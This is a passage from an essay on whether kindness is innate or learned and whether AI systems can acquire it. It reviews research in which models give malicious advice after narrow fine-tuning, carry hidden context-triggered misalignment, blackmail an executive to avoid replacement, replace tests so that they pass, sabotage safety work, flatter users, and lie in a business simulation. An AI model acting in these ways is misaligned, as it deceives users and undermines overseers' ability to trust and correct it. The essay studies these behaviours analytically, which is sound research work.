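All the differences in the children's kindness scores come from how genotype and nursery combine. Changing either a child's genotype or her nursery would move her score by 8 points. But the average score is the same for genotypes A and B, and the same across the nurseries, so neither genes nor nurseries seem to make a difference when only averages are compared.

If either nursery closed, every remaining difference would be genetic, and a heritability of 100 percent would be correct. But A would look like the genotype for kindness if the busy nursery closed, and B would if the quiet one did. The heritability figure would not show this reversal.

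The simple twin method does no better when both nurseries are open. Suppose twins always go to the same nursery, and fraternal twins have the same genotype three times in four. Identical twins then always have the same score, so their correlation is 1. Fraternal twins have the same score when their genotypes match and opposite scores when they don't, so their correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The method puts heritability at 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, or 100 percent, and the effect of the shared environment at zero. But if every child switched nurseries, every 10 would become a 2 and every 2 would become a 10.

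Real cases are probably rarely this extreme. In the study of adopted children, for example, praise seemed to remove an inherited risk of callousness but didn't reverse it. The nursery example doesn't imply that development is too complicated to study. Someone who knew all four scores could then investigate why a busy nursery suits one genotype and not the other.

### Innate as unlearned

Many philosophers and psychologists still think the word "innate" is useful if it means something narrower. Richard Samuels proposed that a mental trait is innate if psychology can't explain how a person acquired it and it appears in the course of normal development. Learning is a psychological process, so anything learned fails the first condition. He added the second condition because brain damage can make people believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse. Psychology can't explain how they acquired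 that belief, but nobody would call it innate.

Critics replied that Samuels hasn't explained what counts as normal. Depression is common among teenagers and often has no psychological explanation, but that doesn't make it innate. The philosopher J. Brendan Ritchie instead defines innate as unlearned, where learning is any process that extracts information from input according to a set of rules. Carruthers adopts this definition because it fits the dispute in psychology. Both sides accept that some ability to learn must be unlearned, since nobody can learn how to learn from nothing. They disagree about whether people start with a few general ways of learning or many specialized ones.

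I think this defense mostly works. "Did she learn it?" is a clear enough question about a word, a rule or a fear of dentists, but it is less clear about the duckling, whose own calls change how it hears a different call. Mameli and Bateson add that scientists disagree about what learning is, so the same change in the brain can be learning on one theory and not on another. In such cases, describing what the experience does is more useful than arguing about whether to call it learning.

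### Do reward circuits have to be inborn?

Byrnes avoids many of these problems because he asks which signals reward or punish a person and what she learns from them, instead of claiming that whole traits such as kindness are innate. A developmental systems theorist could reply that the reward circuits also develop, so experience must be involved there too. Whether that undermines his division between innate drives and learned values depends on what the experience changes.

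Experience sometimes changes only the strength of a reward. Living with more companions, for example, may raise S, the amount of company that satisfies a mouse. If S is 60 minutes a day for a mouse from a crowded cage and 20 for a mouse that grew up with one sister, then after ten minutes of company their remaining needs are 50 and 10 minutes. Experience has made one mouse much needier, but both have a circuit that makes company rewarding, so this example poses no problem for Byrnes's division.

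Experience can also change what sets off the reward. Rats that grew up with another strain mostly helped that strain and not their own. Byrnes's theory depends on changes like this, because his short-term predictors bring learned knowledge into the reward function. We could therefore learn little about what is inborn from a list of everything an adult finds rewarding. The division between innate and learned still makes sense, but the innate side has to include both the original circuit and the rules by which experience can change it.

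The distinction between innate and learned is harder to apply if general learning creates the reward itself, as it may do with approval. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* suggests that natural selection could act on the process by which children learn to want approval. Evolution might then have favored wanting approval, and almost every child might come to want it, even though each had to learn to. Byrnes's question would still have an answer, which is that approval was not in the original reward function. But we couldn't infer that from the usefulness of wanting approval or from the fact that nearly everyone wants it.

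### Where do norms come from?

Research on norms shows that two theories can have much in common even when one seems to favor nature and the other culture. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) defines a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do, which holds whether or not any law or institution backs it. People follow norms partly as ends in themselves and tend to get angry at those who break them.

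Every known society has norms, but their content varies enormously. The Semai of the Malaysian rain forest forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America allow people to settle disputes by violence and admire bravado. Almost all societies forbid sex within the immediate family, but brothers and sisters openly married each other in Roman Egypt. Sripada and Stich infer that people learn the content of norms but have inborn mechanisms specialized for learning and following them. In Stich's summary of the model, people use one mechanism to identify norms that others enforce by punishment and to work out their content. A second mechanism stores these norms, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish violators.

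In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that genes contribute much less. On her account, evolution improved people's general ability to learn and remember, drew their attention to faces and voices, and made social rewards more powerful. None of these changes is specific to norms. She thinks young children comply because doing so has brought them smiles and hugs, and object to unusual behavior partly because they find unfamiliar things unpleasant. They learn to think about what others expect and what the rules allow only later, largely through conversation.

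She also explains how a child could learn to follow a norm for its own sake. A Victorian child stands up whenever an adult enters the room, and adults smile at her. After many repetitions, standing up feels rewarding in itself, and she no longer does it for the smiles. Following a norm for its own sake is therefore not good evidence of an inborn norm system. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, Kelly finds the case for such a system powerful, but says that nobody has yet shown convincingly that it has a motivation of its own. It may instead motivate people through anger, disgust or the urge to imitate.

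The universality of norms doesn't settle the matter either. Societies with similar problems, whose members have similar general abilities, could arrive at similar solutions independently. Heyes also cites evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. Children aged 4 to 13 who had heard that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, and said things like "that's not allowed". She thinks a mechanism built to detect rules shouldn't make this mistake so often. I find this argument less persuasive, because what most people do is often a good clue to what they will punish.

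Another objection to Heyes's theory is that norms have mattered for so long that genes for learning them more easily should have spread. She answers with research on fear. Snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers do, but people seem to learn to fear both in the same way, and the two fears fade equally fast. Evolution seems to have changed what people notice without changing how they learn about it. This is only an analogy, and norms may be different.

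On norms, Byrnes is closer to Heyes than to Sripada and Stich. His Approval Reward could teach a child almost any norm without a mechanism that stores rules, and Heyes agrees that people are unusually sensitive to social rewards. Sorting the theories into "innate" and "learned" would probably put Byrnes and Heyes on opposite sides and obscure this similarity. None of these accounts of norms explains why people care about each other.

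### Questions that researchers could answer

Several narrower questions could replace the choice between innate and learned. One is whether a response needs a particular experience. For example, a baby born deaf has never heard herself cry. If doctors give her an implant that lets her hear, researchers could play her another baby's crying before she has heard much of her own. If the crying upset her more than an equally harsh noise, that would be strong evidence against Heyes's explanation of contagious crying. The opposite result would be weaker evidence for it, because an implant distorts sound.

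Another question is whether experience creates a social reward or only adjusts it. Researchers could raise mice with as little contact as possible and record from the "reunion" neurons in the hypothalamus when the mice first met a companion. A normal response would suggest that the circuit forms without company. If the neurons didn't respond, that would show that the circuit needs company to form or to keep working, but not that mice have to learn the response.

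To find out how genes and upbringing combine, researchers could raise several strains of mice both alone and in groups, then report the results for each combination, as in the nursery table, rather than a single percentage. They can't do this with children, but adoption studies can compare how children with the same inherited risk turn out in different homes.

Researchers can also test whether people have learning mechanisms specifically for norms. In some experiments, three-year-olds watch an adult use an object and then protest when a puppet uses it differently. Heyes suggests rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If the protests come from general learning, children should start to protest when the puppet copies the adult. If they come from an inborn norm system, the rewards should make little difference. A brain scan couldn't replace this experiment.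 Vogel and Lockwood (2023) argue in *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation* that researchers need to test how people learn separately from where in the brain they do it. Heyes (2023) agrees in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that different brain areas can learn in the same way.

Finally, researchers could test why people keep following a norm after learning it. They could teach children an arbitrary rule, such as tapping a box before opening it, and smile whenever a child obeys. Later, the researchers would stop reacting but make clear that the rule still applies. If the children obey because the association with smiles made obeying feel good, they should gradually stop, although habit could slow this down. If an inborn system makes them want to follow any rule they believe is in force, they should keep tapping.

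## Can a language model learn kindness from text?

Language models learn from text how kind people talk and act, and further training can make them act that way most of the time. But this good conduct is easy to disrupt. One polite model started recommending bank robbery after being trained on a few thousand examples of bad advice about car maintenance. The experiments so far don't show whether any model cares about people.

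### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The model goes through a huge amount of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. The training process then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. The usual measure of its error is

loss = −ln P(actual next word)

The loss is zero if the model gave the actual word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

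Suppose that in many stories a girl's friend starts to cry, and she hugs him in 70 percent of them and laughs at him in the other 30 percent. A model that gives the hug a probability of 0.7 and the laugh 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the hug 0.99 seems kinder, but its average loss is 1.39 because each story in which she laughs adds a large loss. Training would push it back toward 0.7. Pretraining therefore favors a model that reproduces the proportion of kindness in its text, and the loss formula doesn't take anyone's welfare into account.

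A child feels hunger and pain, and she may have inborn social drives, so some outcomes are better for her than others regardless of what she predicts. She can also predict what a bully will say next without being inclined to say it. Byrnes thinks people copy each other because they want to, for example because they admire someone. A language model can copy people without such a motive, because it produces text by choosing from its own predictions. It can therefore copy kindness without a reason to be kind, and it will copy cruelty just as easily if the preceding text makes cruelty likely.

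### A cast of characters

Text contains both saints and murderers, so something has to determine which of them a model imitates. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation based on their experience at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. To predict what people write, a model has to represent what different people want, believe and tend to do. By the end of pretraining, it can simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then give it further training, called post-training, which includes training on conversations with users. On this account, post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, who is like a character in a story that the language model writes.

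The theory that the Assistant is built largely from human characters would explain some odd behavior. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. If the theory is right, the Assistant's kindness would come from the kind people in its training text.

One interpretation is that a language model copies the kind behavior recorded in text without having the human drives that produced it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes describes language models as "substantially sculpted by human imitation", so he isn't surprised that they behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Many people find this behavior hopeful, while pessimists reply that it is fake, brittle or unstable and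 will break down as models become more powerful.

Byrnes is most concerned about later systems. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will differ systematically from today's language models even if it comes out of the same research. An imaginary optimist in the piece objects that Byrnes has no evidence for this, and he replies that there is no evidence either way. In the comments, a reader suggested that optimists would expect a system built on imitating humans to keep human-like goals even as further training made it much more capable.

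On the second interpretation, people's values are learned too, so a model that learns a kind character from text may be kind in much the same way as a person. Millidge's account of human values as mostly learned concepts gives this view some support, but it also ties those concepts to reward, and pretraining doesn't. Post-training might, and the next section discusses whether human feedback can replace a social reward.

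Critics doubt that choosing a good character is enough. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that neither Anthropic nor anyone else knows how to make an AI learn and grow exactly as people do. A kind person usually stays kind through decades of new experience, but an AI that learns differently might not. Once training ends, a language model's settings don't change while people use it, so its kind habits don't fade for lack of reward, as a child's might. Further training could still change those habits.

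### Bad car advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained security flaws the user had not requested. Afterward the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Training on wrong advice can make a model misaligned, as training on flawed code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 questions on each. They then asked the models 44 varied questions and counted answers as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wrong advice on any of the subjects made the model broadly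 misaligned, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original model made its responses malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behavior. This supports the persona account, because bad advice seems to have activated a kind of character that the model already represented.

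Marks and colleagues compare this kind of training to evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to slip a flaw into someone's code. Each flawed answer divides the odds of honesty by ten, so after three the odds are about 10 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. But if the user asked for flawed code, an honest assistant is as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. This would explain the otherwise puzzling result that adding such a request to the training examples largely prevents the broad misalignment, though Marks and colleagues think that treating training purely as evidence is too simple.

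A change of character may be only part of the explanation. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on either flawed or safe code. They scored the models' answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behavior.

| Model | Before training | After safe code | After flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
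| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Each model also answered a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. Before the further training, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings in 19 percent of its answers. After training on flawed code, that rose to 73 percent, which suggests that it was playing all these characters more crudely. But training on safe code also raised the figure, to 48 percent, so further training of any kind seems to cause part of the change. None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge after training on flawed code.

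These experiments show that a model's tendency to act kindly can collapse while most of its knowledge survives. Kindness in people seems harder to disrupt. Someone whose employer made her write bad advice about cars might become cynical, but we would not expect her to start recommending bank robbery. Byrnes could explain this difference by the fact that she would still find other people's suffering unpleasant. Another explanation is that her character formed over a lifetime of experience, so it is harder to change than a role a model has recently learned to play.

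### Good conduct with exceptions

A little further training can appear to cure emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on only 200 harmless examples, and it stopped giving misaligned answers on their test.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could look well behaved on the standard questions but still give malicious answers when a prompt resembled the coding examples. Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect. With a mix of 20 percent flawed code and 80 percent ordinary conversation, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 22.3 percent when the researchers asked for the answer as Python code.

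Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were for fish dishes containing poison, and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

Shard theory, which ties values to the contexts that formed them, fits this pattern fairly well. An observer who had never seen the model in a fishing context would have thought it harmless. People's kindness also depends on context, but a person who threatened others only on fishing trips would seem very strange.

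Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment varies from question to question even without special cues, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict how well aligned its answers will be afterward. What the model learned earlier therefore partly determines where bad examples cause its conduct to fail.

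### Stories about well-behaved machines

If a model's conduct comes from characters in its training text, better characters should improve that conduct. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by commercial standards. All the models were trained on about the same amount of web text, but the researchers varied what it contained about AI. For two of the models, they added artificial news articles, textbook chapters, stories and other documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's added documents showed AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

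The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, the model had to design its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the model's values instead of the developers'. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
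|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is impressive, particularly the second figure, because the researchers wrote no documents about those situations. The model must have learned something more general than a list of answers. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 51 percent could reflect confusion as easily as a bad character.

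Part of the benefit remained after post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

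At the end of pretraining, the test mostly measures knowledge, since the model is predicting what an AI assistant would do. After post-training it comes closer to measuring a tendency, but the model only chooses between two descriptions, with no consequences. The situations also mostly concern deception, power and obedience to developers, so a model could get all of them right and still be indifferent to a crying child. The experiment is good evidence that text shapes which character a model plays, but it doesn't show much about how that character would act under pressure.

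### Desperation and blackmail

Researchers at Anthropic have put a model's good conduct under more pressure by changing its internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as calm, guilt or desperation. They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they calculated

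emotion pattern = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all emotions

They also removed some variation unrelated to emotion. They could then add a little of a pattern while the model was running, which is called steering, and see how its behavior changed.

In one test, the Assistant worked at a fictional company and learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. It blackmailed him 22 percent of the time without steering, 72 percent with the "desperate" pattern added, and zero percent with the "calm" pattern added. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version recognized the situation as a test so often that it blackmailed no one.

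The steering results are good evidence that these patterns affect what the model does. The patterns are fairly similar before and after post-training, so the model seems to have learned most of them from text. But Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. An author who isn't desperate can still use an accurate idea of desperation to decide what a desperate character will do.

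In the blackmail test, the model's tendency to avoid harm gave way under pressure. That alone doesn't separate the model from people, since desperate people also do things they would normally refuse. Strengthening a "loving" pattern doesn't make the model reliably kinder either. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally disagreed politely. With the pattern strengthened, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the belief.

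The study also bears on Millidge's claim that a learner will represent its own feelings and other people's in much the same way. The model has one set of patterns for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The two sets are arranged alike, with similar emotions close together, but the patterns for the same emotion in the two speakers have almost nothing in common. Learning from text evidently didn't force the model to use one pattern for both. This is only weak evidence about brains, because a model needs to keep track of who is speaking to predict the next line, and it has no body whose pain it could confuse with someone else's.

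Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the Assistant will solve a problem about dice (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Before post-training, the underlying model typically treated the two outcomes in such messages as about equally likely. A preference that developers trained into the Assistant seems to have influenced what the model wrote as the user.

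This could be an aversion to harmful tasks rather than concern for the city. As with the people who disliked firing a fake gun, such an aversion can exist without any concern for the victims, and post-training gives a model plenty of practice at refusing harmful tasks.

### Giving away money

Economists often measure generosity with games in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. These games are hard to interpret when a language model plays them, because the model has no use for money and so sacrifices nothing by sharing it. Its training text also probably includes reports of how people play, so an even split may show only that the model has learned what people usually do or admire.

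Generosity would be more informative if it conflicted with a goal. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. The Assistant's usual honesty evidently didn't hold once the task rewarded something else. But no real customers lost money, and plenty of kind people are ruthless in competitive games. The simulation is better evidence of how the model pursues an assigned goal than of whether it would treat actual people the same way.

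### What the theories of human kindness predict

If Byrnes is right about people, a language model should be kind in ordinary conversation, because text contains a lot of kindness. That kindness should be less reliable when new training pushes against it, since the model has no drive that keeps making other people's welfare rewarding. The experiments with flawed code and bad advice fit this prediction but don't confirm it, because the fragility could instead come from learning values only by reading.

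People who think kindness is learned without special social drives would expect a model to become kind with the right experience. But pretraining supplies little of the experience their theories depend on. Shard theory requires rewards, while Millidge and Heyes both start with a learner that has feelings of its own. A model that lacked kindness after reading a trillion words would therefore not refute any of these theories.

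A kind model wouldn't refute Byrnes either. If inborn drives made the people who wrote its text kind, those drives shaped the model's conduct indirectly. To rule out this influence, researchers would have to remove kindness from the text before training. Tice and colleagues could filter out most discussion of AI with word lists, which flagged about 9 percent of their pretraining documents. Kindness would be far harder to remove, because it shows in how people answer questions, write recipes and apologize for being late.

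Toddlers help adults long before they can read. Even if a model became kind without any human influence, that would show only that kindness can develop this way, not that it does in children.

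## Can human feedback replace an inborn social reward in AI systems?

Human feedback can make a language model considerate in most conversations, but it doesn't fully replace the social rewards that Byrnes describes in people. It rewards answers people like, and people often like to hear that they are right. Researchers have proposed several ways to give AI systems something closer to a social drive and have tried a few in simple settings.

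### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers have a language model write two answers to the same message and ask a person, called a rater, which is better. They collect many of these choices and fit a preference model to them. This is a second network that gives any answer a score, r, including answers that no rater has seen. A widely used formula, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores with choices:

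P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If answers A and B have the same score, each has an even chance of winning. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer A's chance of winning gets to 1.

The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The training aims for the largest possible value of

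average score − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. This problem has an exact solution, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) sets out. With only two possible answers, it reduces to

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose a user shows the model a mediocre poem. Answer A flatters him, answer B is honest, and raters choose the flattery 60 times in 100. The gap in scores is then ln(60/40), or about 0.405. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, how often it flatters after training depends on β.

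| β | Odds of flattery multiply by | Flattering answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98 |

When β is 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters preferred it, but lowering β to 0.1 makes it give nearly everyone the answer that only six in ten raters preferred. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it also shifts the model toward the majority's answer.

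A higher β would limit the flattery, but it would also weaken the lessons developers want the model to learn. If raters choose a gentle answer over a cruel one 90 times in 100, a model trained with β at 1 still gives the cruel answer 10 times in 100, while a model trained with β at 0.1 almost never gives it.

The effect of the training also depends on how the model behaved beforehand. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the training changes little if the model was already nearly certain how to answer. In the poem example with β at 0.1, a model that flattered 1% of the time before training would do so about 37% of the time afterwards, while one that started at 0.01% would reach only about 0.6%.

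Other ways of using the same comparisons don't remove the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method that trains the language model on raters' choices without a separate preference model, but the method has the same optimum. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several drafts, and send the user the one the preference model scores highest. If half of all drafts flatter the user and these always score higher, the highest-scoring of six drafts will be flattering about 98% of the time.

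### Why models flatter

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, while other researchers include excessive praise. Human raters seem to encourage it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. That work also examined existing records of human choices between answers and found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views.

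Shapira and colleagues report that sycophancy often gets worse after training on human preferences and tends to increase with model size. They argue that the source must be the scores used in training, because training toward a score can amplify a bias in it but can't create one. In their experiments, preference models commonly scored agreement higher than correction, and the trained models' behavior shifted toward agreement.

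Checking that honest answers score higher on average isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose every honest answer scores 0. Nine in ten flattering answers score −0.1, but one in ten is so charming that it scores 0.4. Flattery then averages −0.05, slightly below honesty. If the model starts out equally likely to flatter or be honest and β is 1, training reduces flattery slightly, from 50 to 49 answers in 100. Stronger training, with β at 0.1, raises flattery to 85 in 100 because it heavily favors the few charming answers. Developers who tested only with β at 1 would have concluded that their scores were safe.

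In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts, including one from OpenAI, that attribute such failures to giving too much weight to short-term signs of what users like. A thumbs-up records how a user felt on reading an answer, before they could see the results of acting on it.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that agree with the user. They work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the poem example, the penalty takes 0.405 off the flattering answer's score, which leaves the model flattering 50 times in 100. The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that had already picked up flattery from the text it was trained on would keep it. Developers would also need a reliable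 way to detect agreement and to avoid penalizing the model for agreeing with users who are right.

Another approach is to replace some of the raters' judgments with written principles, such as the constitution Anthropic has written for its models. One reader of Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* explained that a language model interprets such documents to produce the reward for training. A principle against flattery could reverse the raters' 60–40 preference for it, so that training discourages flattery. But this works only for flattery that the judging model recognizes. If it misses a subtle compliment, that answer keeps its advantage, and training may replace obvious flattery with the subtle kind.

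Written principles also let people read and argue about what developers want. The reward then partly conveys a goal, as a father's praise for a tidy room does. But the model may only learn which answers the judge approves of, without adopting the goal.

### Rewarding what people do and what they believe

Byrnes's Sympathy and Approval Rewards differ from human feedback in what sets them off, where they come from and how long they last.

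| | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward | Human feedback in RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Believing that a friend is happy or unhappy | Believing that a friend thinks well or badly of you | The text of an answer |
| Where it comes from | A circuit in the person's own brain | The same circuit | Other people's choices, usually through a preference model |
| How long it lasts | For life | For life | Usually until training ends |

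Human feedback resembles Approval Reward more than Sympathy Reward, because raters reward the model for answers they approve of. As might be expected, it produces flattery, which Byrnes also expects from people who want approval. But a person who flatters a friend about his poems can imagine the friend's annoyance at finding out, and that thought is unpleasant. Raters can't penalize flattery for its later effects, because they read each answer once and never learn what came of it.

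In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. RLHF is behaviorist, but Byrnes thinks human social rewards are not, because they depend on what the person is thinking. He points out that a behaviorist punishment for lying in effect punishes getting caught.

Suppose a lie that goes unnoticed earns a score of 1, a lie that the rater catches earns −1, and an honest answer earns 0.5. If raters catch a share p of all lies, lying earns 1 − 2p on average, which beats honesty when they catch fewer than one lie in four. Now suppose the liar is a person who also feels a punishment of 0.6 whenever she knows her lie will hurt someone she likes. Such a lie earns her at most 0.4, so honesty is better for her even if nobody could catch her.

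Byrnes concludes that behaviorist rewards will eventually lead to AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for chances to misbehave. His argument mainly concerns the brain-like systems he expects people to build, but he thinks it would also apply to language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning instead of predicting text. The argument is weaker for a model whose conduct comes largely from the characters in its training text, because a model that plays an honest character may not produce many lies for the raters to miss.

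### What happens when the reward stops

Byrnes thinks people keep a desire only as long as reward supports it. *Social drives 1* gives the example of someone who tries an activity she used to like and finds it completely miserable and embarrassing. She might try it once more, but probably not ten more times.

A language model's settings, or weights, by contrast, usually stay fixed once people start using it, so neither its kindness nor its faults can fade for lack of reward. A woman who praises a friend's hopeless business plan and then watches him lose his savings will probably be franker next time. A deployed model will give the next user the same praise unless its developers notice the problem and retrain it. If they retrain it for some other purpose, the new training won't reward its earlier kindness unless they design it to.

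Lifelong learning makes kindness more stable only if the reward is good. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that the longer an agent's desires adapt to its reward, the more closely they match the reward's mistakes. An AI that kept learning from human feedback might eventually discover that it could get positive feedback by kidnapping people's families. Today's models don't usually keep learning this way, and their fixed weights give some protection against this problem.

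Stopping the learning at some point would be an obvious compromise, and Byrnes thinks human compassion already involves a version of it. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a series of secret deals. On the first day, he can press a button that puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and in return 100,000 people will never catch HIV. He presses it. The deals then get worse, and on the tenth day he refuses to destroy a planet of peaceful aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea.

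Over such a series, an AI with a behaviorist reward would benefit each time it broke a small rule without getting caught, so it would learn that breaking rules in secret is generally a good idea. Byrnes, by contrast, refuses the tenth deal because the thought of the dead aliens is unpleasant in itself. The learned predictor behind this reaction updates only when real people are in front of him, so his experience with absent victims doesn't weaken it.

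The example relies on Byrnes's sense of what he would do, but many people have grown used to harming strangers they never see. He accepts that people find many ways around their compassion. Still, the idea that some learned reactions should stop updating in some situations is more precise than a choice between always learning and never learning.

Byrnes thinks it would be too crude simply to switch off all changes to an AI's desires after a set time. The AI would then have to apply old desires to situations its training never covered, and the result would depend on which experiences it happened to have before the cutoff. He offers no solution and describes the choice as "pick your poison".

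### Cheating on the test

An AI is reward hacking when it gets a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Byrnes mentions a program that earns points when the code it writes passes a set of tests. It can earn them by writing good code or by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment on what else a model learns when it cheats like this. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging work on AI safety. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared.

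This matches the result with flawed code, where having the user ask for the flaws largely prevented the wider damage. The reward was the same in both versions of Anthropic's experiment, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. What the cheating implied about the model's character seems to have mattered as well. Because the researchers had shown the model how to cheat, the experiment gives little evidence of how often a model would start cheating on its own.

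In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation showing that OpenAI's agents could work together on a real break-in, apparently to find out how a test scored them. The investigation doesn't show that a missing social drive was the cause.

### Maternal instincts and moral rewards

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested in 2025 that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". He reasoned that a mother and her baby are our best example of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that protects people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, who has long argued for AI with built-in objectives, was more sympathetic and said those objectives should include empathy and submission to humans.

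Li's objection has some merit, because good mothers often overrule their babies. A system that cared for adults as a mother cares for an infant might keep them safe but pay little attention to what they wanted. Harlow's experiments with isolated monkeys also suggest that a maternal drive isn't enough without the right experience. Hinton describes a result that people would like, but developers would still have to work out which reward and what kind of experience would produce it.

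One direct method is to write moral rewards by hand. Elizaveta Tennant and her colleagues did this with a small language model that played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

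A reward based on a rule could subtract points whenever the model betrays a partner who cooperated in the previous round. A reward based on outcomes could instead give the model the two players' combined points, which are 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore always adds 2 to the total, even against a partner who betrays every time, so a model trained on outcomes should let such a partner exploit it forever. A model trained on the rule could betray that partner in return without a penalty.

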